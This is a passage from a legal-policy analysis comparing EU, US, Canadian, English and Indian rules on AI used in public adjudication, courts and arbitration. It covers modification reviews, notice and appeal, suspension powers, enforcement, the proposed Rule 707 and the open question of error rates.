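The AI Act requires a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the supplier did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A supplier can therefore describe changes in advance, much as the FDA allows for medical devices. But the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan, while the supplier of a court system assesses its own.

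Canada's simpler test requires a department to update its impact assessment when the system's function or scope changes. An update would clearly be required if the benefit agency's system went from drafting refusals to issuing them. It might not be required for a new model that wrote the same kinds of letters for the same kinds of claims, although Posner and Saran's replications suggest that a new model could change what influences the result. The English steering group must clear new products and new uses, but a supplier's update to an approved tool is arguably neither.

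In American law, agencies must normally announce a binding rule and let the public comment before adopting it. A software change may also require this process, because it can have the same effect as changing a rule when officials must use the software, as *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) argues. The US immigration enforcement agency changed its risk assessment tool, without formal rulemaking, so that the tool could no longer recommend release. One study that Talbert cites estimated that this change halved the number of releases.

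Talbert's second example is eCAT, a program that officials must use when they make first-level disability decisions for the Social Security Administration. It leads them through a series of questions and writes the official explanation. The agency once changed eCAT, but not the regulation itself, to stop officials from basing a decision on a particular rule by mistake. Talbert worries that when a program leaves out a permissible line of reasoning, a court sees only the explanation the program produced and has no reason to ask what is missing.

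Talbert would require public comment only for material changes to systems that officials must use, that restrict lawful reasoning across many cases, and that help to produce the record courts review. This limit is sensible when a change removes an option such as release. Requiring comment could do harm when the change is a repair, because correcting a fault also changes outcomes and public consultation can take months. An agency that found its system misreading doctors' letters should be able to fix it first and explain afterwards.

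### Notice, appeal and the power to stop

The AI Act will require the agency to tell the warehouse worker that it used a high-risk system in deciding her claim. If the decision has legal effects, she can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She can complain to the national authority, but the Act does not create a new appeal on the merits, so she would still have to appeal to a tribunal under national law.

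Canada requires that claimants get notice before the decision and an explanation after it. At impact levels 3 and 4, a person must also make the final decision. M-25-21 requires agencies to offer human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, but its minimum practices do not include telling each person that AI was involved. A claimant who doesn't know that software processed her doctor's letter may never ask for a person to read it.

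Current rules usually require judges to check AI output rather than disclose that they used AI. The English guidance that accompanies the statement, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), stresses that judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. The statement goes further and forbids the use of AI to replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. Kerala likewise prohibits the use of AI to reach findings or decide cases. Litigants can seldom tell whether a judge has complied, because they see only the judgment.

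The Indian Supreme Court's ruling on invented precedents in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* is binding law, unlike a policy on approved tools. But it helps only litigants who notice that a precedent does not exist, and many AI errors consist of applying real law to misread facts.

The rules on suspending AI systems vary in strength. A European agency with reason to think that its system poses a serious risk must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities. In the United States, agencies had until April 2026 to meet M-25-21's minimum practices for high-impact systems, and must stop using any that do not comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report waivers to the budget office.

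### Who can make an agency comply

In the EU, who enforces the rules depends on how an AI system is used and who supplies it. If one company develops both a benefit agency's system and the model beneath it, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, will supervise the company, and a national authority will supervise the agency. If investigators trace a fault to both the model and the agency's instructions, the two supervisors will have to agree on who should repair what.

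The European Union made an exception for the administration of justice, where national authorities supervise the supplier as well. They may inspect the system but may not interfere with judges as they decide cases. This limit protects judges from official pressure, but a court might also cite it to stop an authority from having experts re-decide a sample of its cases.

The AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises and appoint outside auditors. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company cooperates. For breaches of the main duties, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined. In some countries, therefore, the supplier could be fined for a failure even if the agency that ignored the warnings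 could not.

The American and Canadian instructions rely mainly on officials supervising other officials. This can work when the central office carries out checks and the agency fears the result. Michigan's agency disputed the federal objection to its automated fraud findings, which shows the risk of relying on this kind of supervision.

There is little evidence yet of how well anyone complies with these rules. Nobody can measure compliance with European duties that have not begun. Canadian departments publish assessments and peer reviews, so outsiders can check that the documents exist, but a published assessment does not show that later monitoring took place. The English pilots provide evidence of preparation but do not show how judges use the tools afterwards.

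### The proposed American evidence rule

A separate US proposal, Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence, such as AI output, without an expert witness. The judge would have to find that the evidence met the standards for expert testimony, including reliable methods that fit the facts of the case. The rule would not apply to the output of simple scientific instruments.

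The proposal went out for public comment in August 2025 and is not in force. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rulemaking. The obstacles include the burden on litigators, disagreement about how to define AI, and the fact that rulemaking moves more slowly than the technology.

Even if the judiciary adopted it, Rule 707 would not cover judges' own use of AI. It would require the judge to examine the reliability of an AI analysis of the warehouse worker's medical records if her opponent offered one, but it would not apply if the judge's own software summarised the same records and left out the doctor's letter. That omission could be harder for her to challenge than an error in her opponent's analysis, because she might never see the summary.

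### What the texts leave open

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for AI adjudicators. A single limit would be hard to justify because a 3% error rate may be acceptable in small claims but not in decisions about imprisonment, and experts often disagree about what counts as an error. Regulators could instead require each agency to choose its own limit and publish it before launch. Otherwise, if an agency's error rate rises from 3% to 6%, it can decide after seeing the figures that 6% is acceptable.

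Engstrom and Ho propose that agencies have people decide a random share of new cases, but the texts do not require this either. An agency could meet a general monitoring duty this way, but it could also choose a cheaper, less informative method. The texts also do not clearly require an agency to reopen old decisions when it discovers a fault. Under the AI Act, a supplier may have to correct or withdraw a faulty system, but people who have already been refused through its use still depend on national law.

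The rules are least settled for arbitration. Under Recital 61 of the AI Act, systems for alternative dispute resolution should count as high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, as an arbitral award normally does. The Act would therefore probably cover an institution that offered an AI arbitrator in Europe. It is less clear how the Act applies when an individual arbitrator uses a general-purpose chatbot to draft an award, since the chatbot's supplier may not have intended that use.

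The American and Canadian instructions apply to government bodies, and the English, Brazilian and Kerala rules apply to courts, so parties to a private arbitration outside Europe must mostly rely on their contract and the institution's own rules. Before they consent, they can ask the institution to disclose the version of the AI system it uses and that version's error rate, and to tell them if it later finds a fault that affected their award.
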